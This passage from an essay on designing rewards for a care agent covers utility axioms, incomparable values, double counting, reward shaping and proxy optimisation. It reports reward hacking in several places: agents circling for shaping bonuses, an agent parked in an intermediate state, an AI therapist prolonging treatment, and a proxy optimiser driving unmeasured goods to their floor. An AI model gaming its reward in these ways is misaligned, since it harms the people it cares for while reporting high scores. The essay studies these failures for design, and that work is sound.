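| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C | Preferences that run in a circle |
| Independence | Mixing two prospects with the same third one, at the same odds, does not change their order | Keeping average health above a limit |
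| Continuity | If B ranks between A and C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B | Strict priority for health |
| Condition on time | Today's events can change how much the future matters, but cannot reverse the order of possible futures | Wanting visitors only after a quiet day |

The first four axioms come from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. They guarantee a utility function, which gives every history a number and ranks lotteries by their average utility. The zero and unit are arbitrary, as with temperature in Celsius, but everything else about the numbers is fixed. So anyone who accepts all four axioms has accepted a common unit, at least for preferences. Someone who can rank everything but denies that there is a common unit has to reject one of the four as it applies to lotteries, or hold that the numbers describe attitudes to gambles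 rather than how good the outcomes are.

These four conditions alone would let a designer reward each step by how much it raised the utility of the whole history, but the agent might then need to remember everything that had happened. The condition on time removes this need by making the value of a history the usual discounted total of rewards, except that γ may vary with what has just happened. R fits this pattern, and gives an hour's visit the same credit after a week alone as after a crowded weekend. If the person wants visitors in the first case and peace in the second, earlier events have reversed their preference between two possible futures. A designer can often fix this by basing the reward on a fuller record, such as one that includes the number of days since the last visit.

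Raz and Chang deny completeness because they hold that neither plan need be at least as good as the other. Recording the person's "neither" as indifference would make the walking plan as good as the company plan, and the company plan as good as the walking plan with a café stop. By transitivity, the plain walk would then be as good as the walk with coffee, which is false. Those who think the person just doesn't know which plan is better can keep completeness, and those who think "better" is vague can say that completeness holds however the word is made precise. Abel and colleagues conclude that anyone who accepts the reward hypothesis can encode only goals without incomparability or incommensurability. Their example is a walk on the beach and breakfast, which seem to have no common measure.

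Strict priority does rank everything, but it violates continuity. Suppose the person cares about average health first and uses mood only to break ties. Prospect A has health 0.7 and mood 0.9, B has health 0.7 and mood 0.5, and C has health 0.6 and mood 0.9. A is better than B, and B is better than C. Continuity requires that some lottery between A and C be exactly as good as B. But even a one-in-a-million chance of C brings average health below 0.7, so B is better than the lottery. With no chance of C, the lottery is just A, which is better than B, so no lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.

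A very large weight on health only approximates giving it strict priority over mood. With weights of 0.999 on health and 0.001 on mood, a full-point gain in mood still makes up for about a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing all health.

Independence also fails for some sensible goals. Bowling and his co-authors show this for goals with a limit attached. Suppose the aim is the highest average mood, provided that average health is at least 0.5. Plan A has health 0.5 and mood 0.4. Plan B has health 0.4 and mood 0.9, so it breaks the limit and A is better. Plan C has health 0.8 and mood 0.5. An equal mixture of A and C has health 0.65 and mood 0.45, while an equal mixture of B and C has health 0.60 and mood 0.70. Both mixtures meet the limit, so the one with B is better, even though A is better than B on its own.

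### Why one number need not be a sum

Preferences can meet all five conditions and still not fit a sum of components. They fit a sum only if the way someone trades some components against each other doesn't depend on the levels of the rest. The economist Gérard Debreu proved in 1960 that this requirement is enough when outcomes are certain, at least three components matter, and the ranking is complete, transitive and continuous. The preferences then fit a sum of separate functions, one for each component. These functions can be curved, but in R they must also be straight lines.

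Flu would break this requirement in the care example. When the person is well (h = 0.8), they prefer a day of visitors (m = 0.5, s = 0.8) to a quiet day (m = 0.6, s = 0.3). When they have flu (h = 0.3), they prefer the quiet day. No sum can represent both preferences, because the health term is the same for both days and cancels out when they are compared. R scores the day of visitors 0.07 higher however ill the person is.

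Choices under risk need a stricter condition, additive independence, which Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa made standard in their 1976 textbook on decisions with multiple objectives. It requires that preferences between gambles depend only on the odds for each component separately, not on which outcomes occur together. For example, with mood and hygiene held fixed, one coin toss might lead to either full health and full contact or neither, while another leads to either full health without contact or full contact without health. Each component has an even chance of being 1 or 0 in both tosses, so a weighted sum gives both tosses the same expected score. Someone who thinks good health is wasted on a lonely person would take the first toss, and someone who dreads losing everything at once would take the second. Both attitudes can satisfy all of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions.

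Some rules pass the test when outcomes are certain but fail it under risk. Multiplying health by contact ranks certain outcomes in the same order as adding the logarithms of health and contact, provided neither is zero. But the average of a logarithm generally differs from the logarithm of the average, so an agent trained on the sum of logarithms would accept different gambles from one trained on the product.

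In *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026) use the name "scalar fallacy" for the assumption that values are linear and can compensate for one another. The name is too broad, because the flu example rules out a sum but not a single number. To show what goes wrong, they gave four language models 91 prompts in which values conflict, people legitimately disagree or vital information is missing. Only 13.7 per cent of the 364 responses recognised the difficulty and handled it suitably. This is a poor result, but they tested only finished models and could not determine whether training on a single number caused it.

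### The dispute over whether one number is enough

AI researchers have also argued about this, with little reference to Raz or Chang. In *Reward is enough* (2021), Silver, Singh and colleagues mainly discuss where intelligence comes from. They propose that perception, language and social skill arise because they help an agent earn reward in a rich environment. A kitchen robot rewarded only for cleanliness would have to learn to recognise dirty utensils and persuade children to make less mess. They think the choice of reward matters little here, and that even a reward for collecting round pebbles could lead an agent to develop tools and run a company. In a footnote, they distinguish this proposal from the reward hypothesis, the claim that rewards can express every goal.

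"Reward is Enough" discusses multiple objectives briefly. It says that a single number can represent weighted combinations of objectives, trade-offs over time and attitudes to risk, and so treats maximising that number as the general problem.

Peter Vamplew and eleven co-authors reply in *Scalar reward is not enough* that a list of rewards is the general case and a single reward is a list with one entry, so methods for lists also work for single rewards, but not the reverse. They add that no single number can represent the strict priority of one reward over another. They argue that animals have many drives that work on different timescales, since pain needs an immediate response while hunger can wait for hours or days. They also argue that an agent that sees each component can prepare policies for several possible priorities at once, whereas one that sees only the total has to learn again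 when priorities change. They allow that a single reward might be enough to produce a very capable AI, but they think it would make harmful behaviour more likely.

The two groups are partly answering different questions. Silver and colleagues say a kitchen robot could instead maximise a healthy-eating index, the user's positive feedback or the user's endorphins, and they expect similar abilities to develop in each case. They may be right, but the choice of reward would still matter to the person being fed. With a care agent, we need to know what it will use its abilities for, and an argument that almost any reward produces intelligence doesn't help with that.

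The two sides disagree about which goals a single number can express. Bowling and his co-authors accept that lists of rewards can express more goals than single rewards can, but point out that the additional goals always violate at least one of the five conditions. A defender of single rewards can therefore call those goals irrational. Vamplew's side can answer that putting safety strictly first is a reasonable goal, and that if the continuity condition forbids it, the condition is too strong. The argument about changing priorities is stronger because it doesn't depend on the conditions, only on the fact that a designer can add up a list of rewards later but can't recover the list from its total.

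*Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, November 2026) supports Vamplew's side on one point. It models agents that choose between completing a task and obeying a rule of conduct. The environment copies agents that took the rewarded action and discards the others. If an agent gives the task any fixed positive weight, its probability of breaking the rule approaches one as the task becomes more valuable, even in situations where people never reward breaking it. A weight of zero prevents this, but the agent then does badly where people often want the task done. The paper favours agents that learn, separately for each situation, how often people reward each action. This result is a stronger objection to fixed weights than to single numbers, since a score that changed with the situation would avoid much of the problem.

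### Does every choice reveal an exchange rate?

Defenders of weights can argue, without relying on axioms, that the agent's choices already imply them. The agent has to do something every morning. If it arranges the lunch club and the person loses 0.2 of health but gains 0.4 of contact, it has in effect treated a unit of health as worth no more than two units of contact. A designer can't avoid this trade-off by refusing to name a rate. Writing the weight down at least lets people see it and argue about it.

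This is a good argument for openness, and every choice does give something up. But a single choice only sets a limit on the rate, and several choices may not fit any rate. Suppose that in March the person chooses the company plan even though the walking plan comes with a café stop, and in May chooses the walking plan even though the company plan comes with a free taxi home. Under a fixed rate, the March choice would mean that the plain company plan is better than the plain walking plan, and the May choice would mean the opposite. Yet if neither plan is better, neither choice was a mistake.

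*Hard Choices* distinguishes picking from plumping, which look the same in a record of behaviour. Someone who takes one of two identical tins of soup has concluded that they are equally good and picks one. Someone who faces incomparable options plumps for one without reaching a conclusion about how they compare. Chang also thinks that when options are on a par, people can commit themselves to one and so give themselves a reason to stay with it. An agent that infers weights from what a person chose last year may then be measuring a commitment that the choice created.

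The defender can still argue that choosing without a fixed rate can leave a person worse off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who gives up a musical career for a slightly worse version of a legal career they had earlier turned down, then gives that up for a slightly worse musical career, and finally pays to return to the original musical career. Each step seemed permissible, but the person ends up where they began with less money. Fixed weights would prevent this, but so would a rule that follows from a suggestion of Broome's. Someone who turns down the good legal career for music has by implication turned down every worse legal career, and should not accept one later without disowning the first decision. A care agent could apply this rule by remembering which plans the person had declined and not offering worse versions of them.

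### Choosing with incomplete preferences

Mathematicians often represent incomplete preferences by a set of utility functions. One option counts as better than another only if every function in the set ranks it higher. In Wlodek Rabinowicz's account of parity, one thing is better than another if people are rationally required to prefer it, and two things are on a par if people may rationally prefer either. Each function in the set can then stand for one permissible ranking of the options.

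Suppose the person regards any weight on health from 0.3 to 0.5 as reasonable, with health and contact sharing 0.6 between them and the other weights fixed. The company plan scores 0.59 throughout, while the walking plan scores from 0.53 to 0.65. Neither scores higher at every weight, so neither is better. Adding the café stop raises the walking plan's score by 0.006 at every weight, which improves the plan but still doesn't make it better than the company plan. This set of weightings therefore reproduces all three premises of the small-improvement argument, which no single function could do. The walking plan would win at every weight only if it raised mood by more than 0.2.

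The agent needs the whole set, not just the lowest and highest score for each plan. The walking plan scores 0.536 to 0.656 with coffee and 0.53 to 0.65 without it. These ranges overlap almost entirely, so someone who saw only the ranges could not tell that coffee is an improvement. In *Parity, interval value, and choice*, Chang objects more generally that representing values by intervals is incompatible with parity.

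An agent with such a set of reward functions first discards every option that some other option beats under all of them. Under the economist Amartya Sen's account of justified choice, it can then take any remaining option, since none is worse than another. This lets it choose balanced outcomes that no fixed weights select. If every weight from 0 to 1 is reasonable, neither constant exercise at (1, 0) nor constant visits at (0, 1) beats the mixture at (0.45, 0.45) under all weights, so the agent may choose the mixture. But if it can also toss a coin between the extremes, the toss averages 0.5 at every weight and the mixture scores only 0.45, so the agent discards the mixture.

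In 2010 Caspar Hare described a further puzzle, which involves chance. Suppose a coin toss will decide the plan, and the agent must choose between two schemes. In the first, heads brings the walking plan and tails the company plan, both with coffee. In the second, heads brings the company plan and tails the walking plan, both without coffee. The first scheme has a higher average under every function, so the agent prefers it. Yet however the coin lands, the person's outcome is not better than the one the second scheme would have given them. Hare thinks the agent is right to choose the scheme with coffee, but philosophers still disagree about whether there is reason to.

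Once the agent has discarded the options that are clearly worse, its next step depends on why the choice between the remaining plans is uncertain. If one plan is better but the person doesn't know which, the agent should look for more information, for example by trying each plan for a month and checking the person's health. If "better" is vague, the designer can reasonably fix a weight within the permitted range. If the plans are on a par, neither more data nor a ruling by the designer will settle the choice, so the agent should leave it to the person.

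## What happens when two components measure the same thing?

When two components overlap, the agent can earn reward twice for a single improvement. This double counting distorts the score even if the designer has given every good its exact weight. Not every overlap causes double counting, and the remedy depends on why the two measurements move together.

### Three kinds of overlap

Sometimes two components measure the same quantity. Suppose the designer distrusts the evening mood question and adds a morning one, also with a weight of 0.3. Mood now has a total weight of 0.6 and outweighs health, although nobody decided that it should. Giving each question a weight of 0.15 restores mood's original total of 0.3.

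Two components can also be separate effects of one cause. A good night's sleep might raise health by 0.1 and mood by 0.1, which adds 0.04 + 0.03 = 0.07 to R. The two readings rise together, but the person really is both healthier and happier, so it is correct to reward the agent for both improvements.

A composite reward can favour the wrong activity when it counts both a means and its end. Suppose company matters to this person only because it cheers them up, but the reward gives contact a weight of 0.2 and mood a weight of 0.3. A visit that raises contact by 0.3 and mood by 0.1 scores 0.06 + 0.03 = 0.09, three times its true value of 0.03. An afternoon of favourite records might raise mood by 0.2 without any conversation, and it would score only 0.06. The agent therefore arranges the visit, and the person gets half the improvement in mood they could have had. It would even invite a cousin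 who lowered mood by 0.1, because 0.06 − 0.03 still leaves a gain of 0.03.

The designer can't tell from the readings alone whether the 0.09 is a mistake. If friendship is good in itself, as many objective list theorists believe, the visit benefits the person in two ways and should earn reward for both. The designer has to ask whether the person would still want the company if it did nothing for their mood.

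Keeping a means such as social contact in the sum can also help when its benefits are delayed. Regular company might prevent a depression that would otherwise begin in three months. With γ = 0.95 per day, a change in mood 90 days away counts for about 1 per cent of a change today, so it would have almost no effect on the agent's choices. A reward for contact now can substitute for that distant benefit, though a γ closer to 1 would address the problem more directly.

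### Declared weights and actual importance

Overlap also affects how much each component contributes to differences in the total score. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, studied this in the indices that rank countries and universities. They imagine a dean who scores staff on publications, teaching and administrative work, standardises the three measures to have equal variance, and weights them equally. Teaching and administration scores have a correlation of 0.7. The squared correlation with the total is then 0.66 for teaching and for administration but only 0.23 for publications. By this measure, teaching counts nearly three times as much as publications, despite the equal weights.

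Their general measure of importance is the correlation ratio, which the statistician Karl Pearson introduced in 1905. For a component xᵢ and a score y it is

Sᵢ = Var(E[y | xᵢ]) / Var(y)

To calculate the correlation ratio for life expectancy, for example, one averages the scores of countries at each level of life expectancy, then divides the variance of those averages by the variance of all the scores. This gives the share of the variance that would disappear, on average, if life expectancy were the same everywhere. When the averages lie on a straight line, the correlation ratio equals the squared correlation between life expectancy and the score.

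Paruolo and colleagues applied the measure to six indices. For each index, they divided every component's weight by the largest weight, and every component's correlation ratio by that of the most heavily weighted component. The largest gap between a component's two resulting fractions shows how far the index departs from its declared priorities, with 0 meaning a perfect match.

| Index | Largest gap | Where weights and importance differ |
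|---|---|---|
| Shanghai university ranking, 2008 | 0.36 | Weights are 10 or 20 per cent, but all six components have similar importance |
| Times Higher Education Supplement university ranking, 2008 | 0.42 | Opinion surveys count for more than declared, and the ratio of teachers to students for less |
| Human Development Index, 2009 | 0.63 | School enrolment has a third of the weight of income but almost the same importance |
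| Human Development Index, 2010 | 0.07 | Very little: three equal weights, nearly equal importance |
| Index of African Governance, 2008 | 0.34 | The rule of law counts for more than four other parts with the same weight |
| Sustainable Society Index | 0.91 | Of two parts with equal weights, one accounts for about two-thirds of the variance and the other for less than a tenth |

In the 2009 Human Development Index, the correlations between components run from 0.70 to 0.81. Each component therefore ranks countries in much the same order, and Paruolo and colleagues call the weights "little more than cosmetic". In the Sustainable Society Index, by contrast, some components are negatively correlated and cancel out in the total. The 2010 Human Development Index multiplies its components and is well balanced. A plain sum would have been just as balanced, because the components have similar variances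 and covariances.

Adjusting the weights until each component's importance matches the declared priorities can require negative weights. Paruolo and colleagues calculated the necessary weights for the five indices that use sums. Only the Sustainable Society Index had a solution in which every weight was positive. In the other four, at least one component would have needed a negative weight, so a country would lose points by improving on that component.

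The same thing can happen in the care example. Suppose the designer rescales all four readings to have a variance of 1 and keeps the weights. Mood and contact have a correlation of 0.8, and no other pair is correlated. Then

Var(R) = 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1² + 2 × 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.396

The covariance of contact with R is 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.44. Squaring this and dividing by 0.396 gives 0.49. The others follow in the same way.

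| Component | Weight | Squared correlation with R if nothing overlaps | With mood and contact correlated at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 0.4 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Mood | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.53 |
| Contact | 0.2 | 0.13 | 0.49 |
| Hygiene | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

Contact now matters more than health, although health has twice the weight. The last column adds up to more than 1 because the variation that mood and contact share appears under both. To restore the declared proportions of 4 : 3 : 2 : 1, the designer would have to cut the weight on contact from 0.2 to about 0.02. If the correlation were above about 0.82, that weight would have to be negative.

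These figures describe how R varies from day to day, which is useful to a relative who wants to know what is behind a bad week. The agent's incentives depend instead on how much its own actions change each reading. Mood and contact might be correlated because sunny weather cheers the person up and brings the neighbours out. The agent can't change the weather, and if it adds an hour of its own chatter, contact rises without mood and adds only contact's own 0.2 per unit to the reward. Two other readings might show no correlation in past records and still rise together whenever the agent arranges a visit. A designer who wants to find double counting in an agent's reward therefore has to look at what happens to each reading when the agent acts. Cutting the weight on contact to 0.02 because of a correlation in old data could be a mistake.

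### Overlap in the dementia robot's reward

Overlaps easily enter real rewards, as in the shopping robot built by Yuan and colleagues. Its reward subtracts one point for each try and one for each timestep, but the designers define the total number of timesteps as the sum of all the tries, so the two penalties amount to a single penalty of two points. This is harmless if the designers intended two points, but anyone who later set the timestep penalty to zero to give patients more time would remove only half the penalty. Discounting adds more pressure for speed. With γ = 0.95, a bonus of 50 points is worth 2.5 points less if it arrives one step later, so each step of delay lowers the return by about 4.5 points in all.

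Anger lowers the reward in three ways. It carries a direct penalty of five points per step. It also makes other difficulties more likely. If the robot keeps quiet, anger raises the chance of forgetfulness at the next step by 7 percentage points, of confusion by 8 and of disengagement by 10, which adds 0.25 points to the expected penalty. The robot gets the bonus for completing a subtask only if the person shows none of the four conditions, so anger also delays the bonus or, after five tries, eliminates it.

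The relative sizes of the penalties therefore don't match how much each condition affects the total reward. If a single condition delays a subtask by one step, anger lowers the reward by 5 + 4.5 = 9.5 points and confusion lowers it by 1 + 4.5 = 5.5, ignoring any later effects. Anger's own penalty is five times that of confusion, but its total effect here is less than twice as large. Disengagement also matters more than its one-point penalty implies. Without help, it raises the chance of anger by 20 percentage points, of confusion by 10 and of forgetfulness by 7, which adds an expected penalty of 0.20 × 5 + 0.10 + 0.07 = 1.17 at the next step alone.

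Whether any of this is double counting depends on what the five points for anger stand for. Q-learning estimates the whole return, so it already accounts for the confusion and delay that anger will cause. The reward counts each harm once if the points cover only the unpleasantness of being angry, but it counts the later trouble twice if the designers meant the points to cover that too. Yuan and colleagues say that anger can be a very negative situation, which fits a penalty for unpleasantness. But they also want anger dealt with first, which may well be because of its consequences, and the agent could have learned those for itself.

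### Means treated as ends

A small reward for a means can do far more damage than the extra visit in the care example. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) show this with a three-state world in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*. An agent starts in a common state, where the reward is 0. At each step it can try to leave, but it succeeds with only a small probability ε. It then reaches an intermediate state, where it loses 1 point per step and can stay or move on. If it moves on, it reaches the goal, receives a large reward M, and returns to the common state.

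When M = 100 and ε = 0.01, a full circuit lasts 102 steps on average, because the agent needs an average of 100 steps to leave the common state. The agent earns 100 − 1 = 99 points per circuit, or about 0.97 per step, and no other policy does better.

Now suppose the designer sees that the intermediate state leads to the goal and gives it a reward of 5, a twentieth of M. A circuit earns 105 points in 102 steps, or about 1.03 per step. But the agent can earn 5 per step by staying in the intermediate state, so it stays there and never reaches the goal again. Its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible result. Any intermediate reward above 0.99 (less than a hundredth of the reward for the goal) would have the same effect.

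The theorem generalises this. Let r be the true reward and V* the value of each state, meaning how far the rewards that follow it under the best policy exceed the long-run average in total. Marklund and colleagues say that a proxy conflates the two if, apart from a change of scale and zero point, it equals

(1 − β)r + βV*

for some β greater than 0 and no greater than 1. They prove that however small β is, as long as it stays above some fixed positive level, an agent that maximises the proxy will earn −1 per step in this world once M is large enough and ε small enough.

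This is consistent with the earlier limit on the harm from wrong weights. The designer's error in the intermediate state is 6 points per step, and the agent loses only about 2. That loss is disastrous because even the best available policy earns less than 1 point per step on average, so an error that is small relative to M can still be large relative to what the agent can earn.

Marklund and colleagues prove the theorem only for this world, but they identify two features that should make other situations dangerous. The agent can't often return to high-reward states, and it can easily return to states that lead to them but are bad in themselves. The overlap between mood and contact lacks the first, since the person can be in a good mood every day. Recovery from a broken hip has both, because the person recovers once but painful exercise sessions can go on indefinitely. An agent that gets a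 bonus for each session may therefore do best by never letting the rehabilitation end.

Their example is an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder. Human therapists ask patients to resist a compulsion, such as washing their hands, for a minute at first and then for longer and longer. If the AI earns reward for each short success and nothing more once the patient is cured, it may keep asking for one-minute efforts.

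An agent that learns its reward from people's choices can acquire such a bonus without a designer writing it by hand. Someone who chooses vegetables over ice cream may like vegetables, or may dislike them and care about health. Marklund and colleagues show that when people choose with the future in mind, a standard learning method that compares single steps recovers the value V* instead of the reward r. In a 2018 experiment with the video game Montezuma's Revenge, an agent with a learned reward climbed to the top rung of a ladder on the way to a key and stayed there.

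### Rewarding progress without changing the goal

If the only reward comes at the end of a long task, an agent that acts at random may never find it. Designers therefore add rewards along the way to speed up learning, which is called reward shaping. The standard warning about it comes from 1998, when Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away, so it rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) quotes their account.

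Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids this. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is higher for states that seem closer to the goal. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives an additional

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

It gains for progress and pays the gain back if it retreats. Over three steps, the discounted total is

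[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

All the potentials in between cancel. If the run never ends and the potentials are bounded, the first term on the right shrinks to zero, and the total is −Φ(s₀) whatever the agent does. Every policy's return from a given start changes by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, notes that single steps around a loop can still earn a positive bonus, but that no policy can raise its total by looping. For tasks that end, the designer usually sets the potential to zero in every final state, so that the agent can't get a larger bonus by choosing where to stop.

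Ng and colleagues also proved that any other bonus for moving between states, unless it only rescales the reward, can change the best policy in some environment. A designer who uses such a bonus therefore needs to know more about the environment.

In the care example, suppose again that company matters only through mood, but that mood improves too slowly for the agent to notice the connection. The designer could remove 0.2s from R and use it as a shaping potential instead. If a visit raises contact from 0.4 to 0.7, the agent receives 0.95 × 0.14 − 0.08 = 0.053. If contact falls back to 0.4 the next day, it receives 0.95 × 0.08 − 0.14 = −0.064. The discounted total is 0.053 − 0.95 × 0.064 = −0.0078. Had contact stayed at 0.4 on both days, the agent would have received −0.004 each day, which gives the same discounted total. The visit brings an early reward but doesn't change the total, so only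 its effect on mood determines whether it was worthwhile. Shaping is the wrong tool if company is good in itself, because it would remove company from the agent's goal. The caregiver model of Song and colleagues, which earns reward for reducing a patient's distress, is a recent use of shaping in care.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, compared the two kinds of bonus by training agents to cross small grids in which they could see only the nearby squares. One bonus rewarded every step closer to the goal and did not penalise steps away. None of the 20 agents with this bonus learned the task, and nearly all their test runs ended in loops. Most agents learned to reach the goal when the bonus used the same distances as a potential.

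But the theorem guarantees only that the best policy stays the same, not that the agent will find it quickly or safely. On a grid with a line of lava, a potential based on straight-line distance brought no clear benefit and raised the share of early training runs that ended in the lava from 22.5 to 53.3 per cent. The potentials were negative everywhere except in final states, where they were zero, so stepping into lava brought an immediate bonus. The bonus didn't change which policy was best over a whole run, but agents early in training responded to it. Khabibullaev and Dandekar got faster learning on this grid with a potential based on the shortest safe path. If a care agent learned on the job, its early mistakes would affect a real person.

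Many current rewards lack even the theorem's guarantee. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) used language models to write rewards without restricting them to the potential-based form. It warns that a bonus at every step can favour longer runs, and that even a one-time bonus for reaching a milestone can change which course of action the agent prefers.

### The case for redundant readings

Overlap has a respectable use in measurement. If two mood questions each equal the true mood plus a random error with variance σ², and the errors have a correlation of ρ, then the error in their average has variance

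σ²(1 + ρ)/2

If the errors in two questions are independent, averaging the answers halves the error variance. If each answer is typically off by 0.2, the average is off by about 0.14. But if the person answers both questions cheerfully out of politeness, the errors might have a correlation of 0.8, and the average is still off by about 0.19.

The argument works when the two components measure the same quantity, their errors are largely independent, and the designer divides the weight between them. Contact can't serve as a second measure of mood because the agent's chatter raises contact without raising mood.

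The benefit is also smaller for an agent than for a doctor judging from a single day's readings. Errors that average out to zero whatever the agent does don't change the average reward of any action, so the best policy stays the same. With noise, the agent only needs more days to find that policy, though this still matters when it learns from one person and receives 365 rewards a year. Double counting, however, changes which policy is best, and more data won't correct it.

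A designer can often get the benefit of a second measurement without the risk by giving it to the agent but leaving it out of the reward. Yuan and colleagues' robot uses a language model to estimate whether the patient is confused or angry, and they acknowledge that the estimate may not match the patient's true state. A second, independent estimate could help the robot choose the right kind of support without adding a term to its reward.

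## What happens to the things the score leaves out?

A sum with overlapping components counts some goods twice, and it may also have omitted variables, which are things of true value that no component measures. In the care example, these include autonomy (making one's own decisions), privacy, dignity and purpose. R can reach its maximum of 1 on a day when the person has none of them.

### Why scores leave things out

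Autonomy, dignity, purpose and privacy are hard to measure for different reasons. A wearable can't detect autonomy, because it records the same data for a walk the person chose and one they gave in to after the fifth reminder. Dignity depends on how help is given, and someone who felt humiliated may prefer not to say so. A sense of purpose can take months to grow or fade, so daily readings would barely change. Privacy is the most awkward to measure, because using a sensor to check whether someone is being watched would reduce their privacy.

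Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare rewards with legal contracts, which rarely cover every circumstance. Designers leave things out because they didn't think of them, because covering them would cost too much, or because nobody knows how to teach them to an agent. Human workers fill many of the gaps from law and custom. Someone hired to carry boxes across a room will walk around a vase that isn't in the contract, since they could lose money, their reputation or their self-respect by breaking it. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes has no such reason to avoid the vase.

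Home care records already have gaps of this kind. Dustin Prestridge, a caregiver writing in Generations, a publication of the American Society on Aging, describes a client who received every planned service and was still one of the loneliest people Prestridge had known. American law requires electronic verification of many publicly funded home visits. The system records the service, the client, the caregiver, the date, the place and the times, but not companionship. Agencies schedule visits to fit the listed tasks, so nobody allots the ten minutes in which a conversation might start. This is one caregiver's account, and tight budgets would shorten visits whatever the system recorded, but it shows that companionship can be left out without anyone having bad intentions.

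### Effort moves towards what is measured

Suppose the person in the care example likes to cook lunch, which takes an hour longer than eating a delivered meal. If the agent orders the meal and fills the hour with conversation, contact rises by 0.10 and R by 0.02. No reading falls, even though the person has lost the cooking, which gave the day a purpose.

Economists call this the multitask problem. Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) studies employers who want several things from a worker but can measure only some of them. If the tasks compete for the worker's time, a bonus for a measured task draws effort away from the rest. For example, teachers whose pay depends on test scores may drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking.

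Sometimes it is best to pay no bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom imagine a homeowner who can measure whether a builder finishes on time, but not the builder's courtesy or attention to detail. The job is worthless to the owner if the builder gives no time to these unmeasured qualities. For a fixed wage, the builder is happy to work up to a point and will divide the time as the owner asks. But with even a small bonus for punctuality, an hour spent on finishing early pays better than an hour on anything else, so the builder spends all the time on speed and the job becomes worthless.

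This extreme result depends on the two tasks being perfect substitutes for the builder. If doing one makes the other easier, rewarding the measured task can help both. For example, a lunch club where the person serves the soup provides both company and purpose, so an agent that arranged it to raise s would also provide some of what R leaves out.

Holmstrom and Milgrom cite evidence from electronics firms, which could employ their own sales staff or use independent representatives on commission. The best predictor of an in-house sales force was difficulty in measuring each person's sales. This fits the theory, since employees usually have weaker sales incentives and so more reason to spend time on customers' goodwill. But the evidence doesn't show how the salespeople spent their time.

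Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply the result to AI. Designers may need to reward a self-driving car less for speed than they could, because considerate driving is much harder to reward. In the care example, the same reasoning favours a lower weight on minutes of conversation. Halving every weight in R would not help, because the agent would still rank its options in the same order. A fixed wage works only because the builder is willing to do some good work without a bonus. An agent that has learned from R alone has no such willingness, and if every weight were zero it would have no reason to choose one action over another.

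### How far the missing goods can fall

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, work out where this shift of effort ends. They describe the world by attributes s₁ to s_L, all of which a person cares about. The true value U(s) rises with every attribute. Resources are limited, which they write as C(s) ≤ 0, where C also rises with every attribute. Each attribute sᵢ can't fall below a minimum bᵢ. The proxy depends on only some of the attributes and rises with each of those. The agent keeps changing the world, within the resource limit, until the proxy is as high as possible.

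Their Theorem 1 is that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its floor. To see why, suppose a missing attribute were still above its floor. The agent could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise a measured attribute. This would increase the proxy, so the state was not final.

In the paper's example, a website ranks posts by advertising revenue and quality of engagement, and ignores diversity of content and the wellbeing of the community. The true value is the sum of all four attributes, and the squares of the attributes can add up to at most 100. Suppose no attribute can fall below zero and the site starts at (2, 2, 6, 6). If the agent wastes nothing and treats the two attributes in each pair alike, the site passes through these states.

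| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and community, each | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 16 |
| 3.74 | 6 | 7.5 | 19.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.74 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the agent uses up spare resources, which harms nothing. It then reaches the best possible state, with a true value of 20, but continues because the proxy can still rise. The last step is the most wasteful, since the proxy gains only 0.14 while the true value loses almost 1.9. Anyone who saw only the first three rows would have judged the proxy excellent.

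In an example from the philosopher Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization*, the damage depends on how far the omitted value can fall. The true value is happiness plus beauty, x + y, the proxy is happiness alone, and the resource limit is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. If beauty can't fall below 0, the agent ends at about (4.25, 0), so the true value is about 4.25. If beauty can fall to −10, happiness rises only to about 4.32, and the true value drops to about −5.7. With a floor of −100, the true value is about −95.7. The agent gives up more and more beauty for tiny gains in happiness because beauty doesn't count towards the proxy.

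Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's Theorem 2 gives the condition under which losses can grow without limit in this way. For every level of true value, however low, the states that are at least that good and that the resources allow, ignoring the floors, must form a compact set. Roughly, this means that going far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than that level. If the condition holds, then for any proxy that omits something and any chosen level, a low enough floor on a missing attribute guarantees that the agent ends at or below that level. If the condition fails for some level, the guarantee fails too.

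The proof extends the argument for Theorem 1. Compactness ensures that, among the states at least as good as the chosen level, one has the highest proxy value. From that state, the agent can slightly lower an attribute the proxy omits, if that attribute is still above its minimum, and spend the freed resources on one the proxy includes. This raises the proxy above its value in any state that meets the chosen level, so an agent that maximises the proxy must end up below that level.

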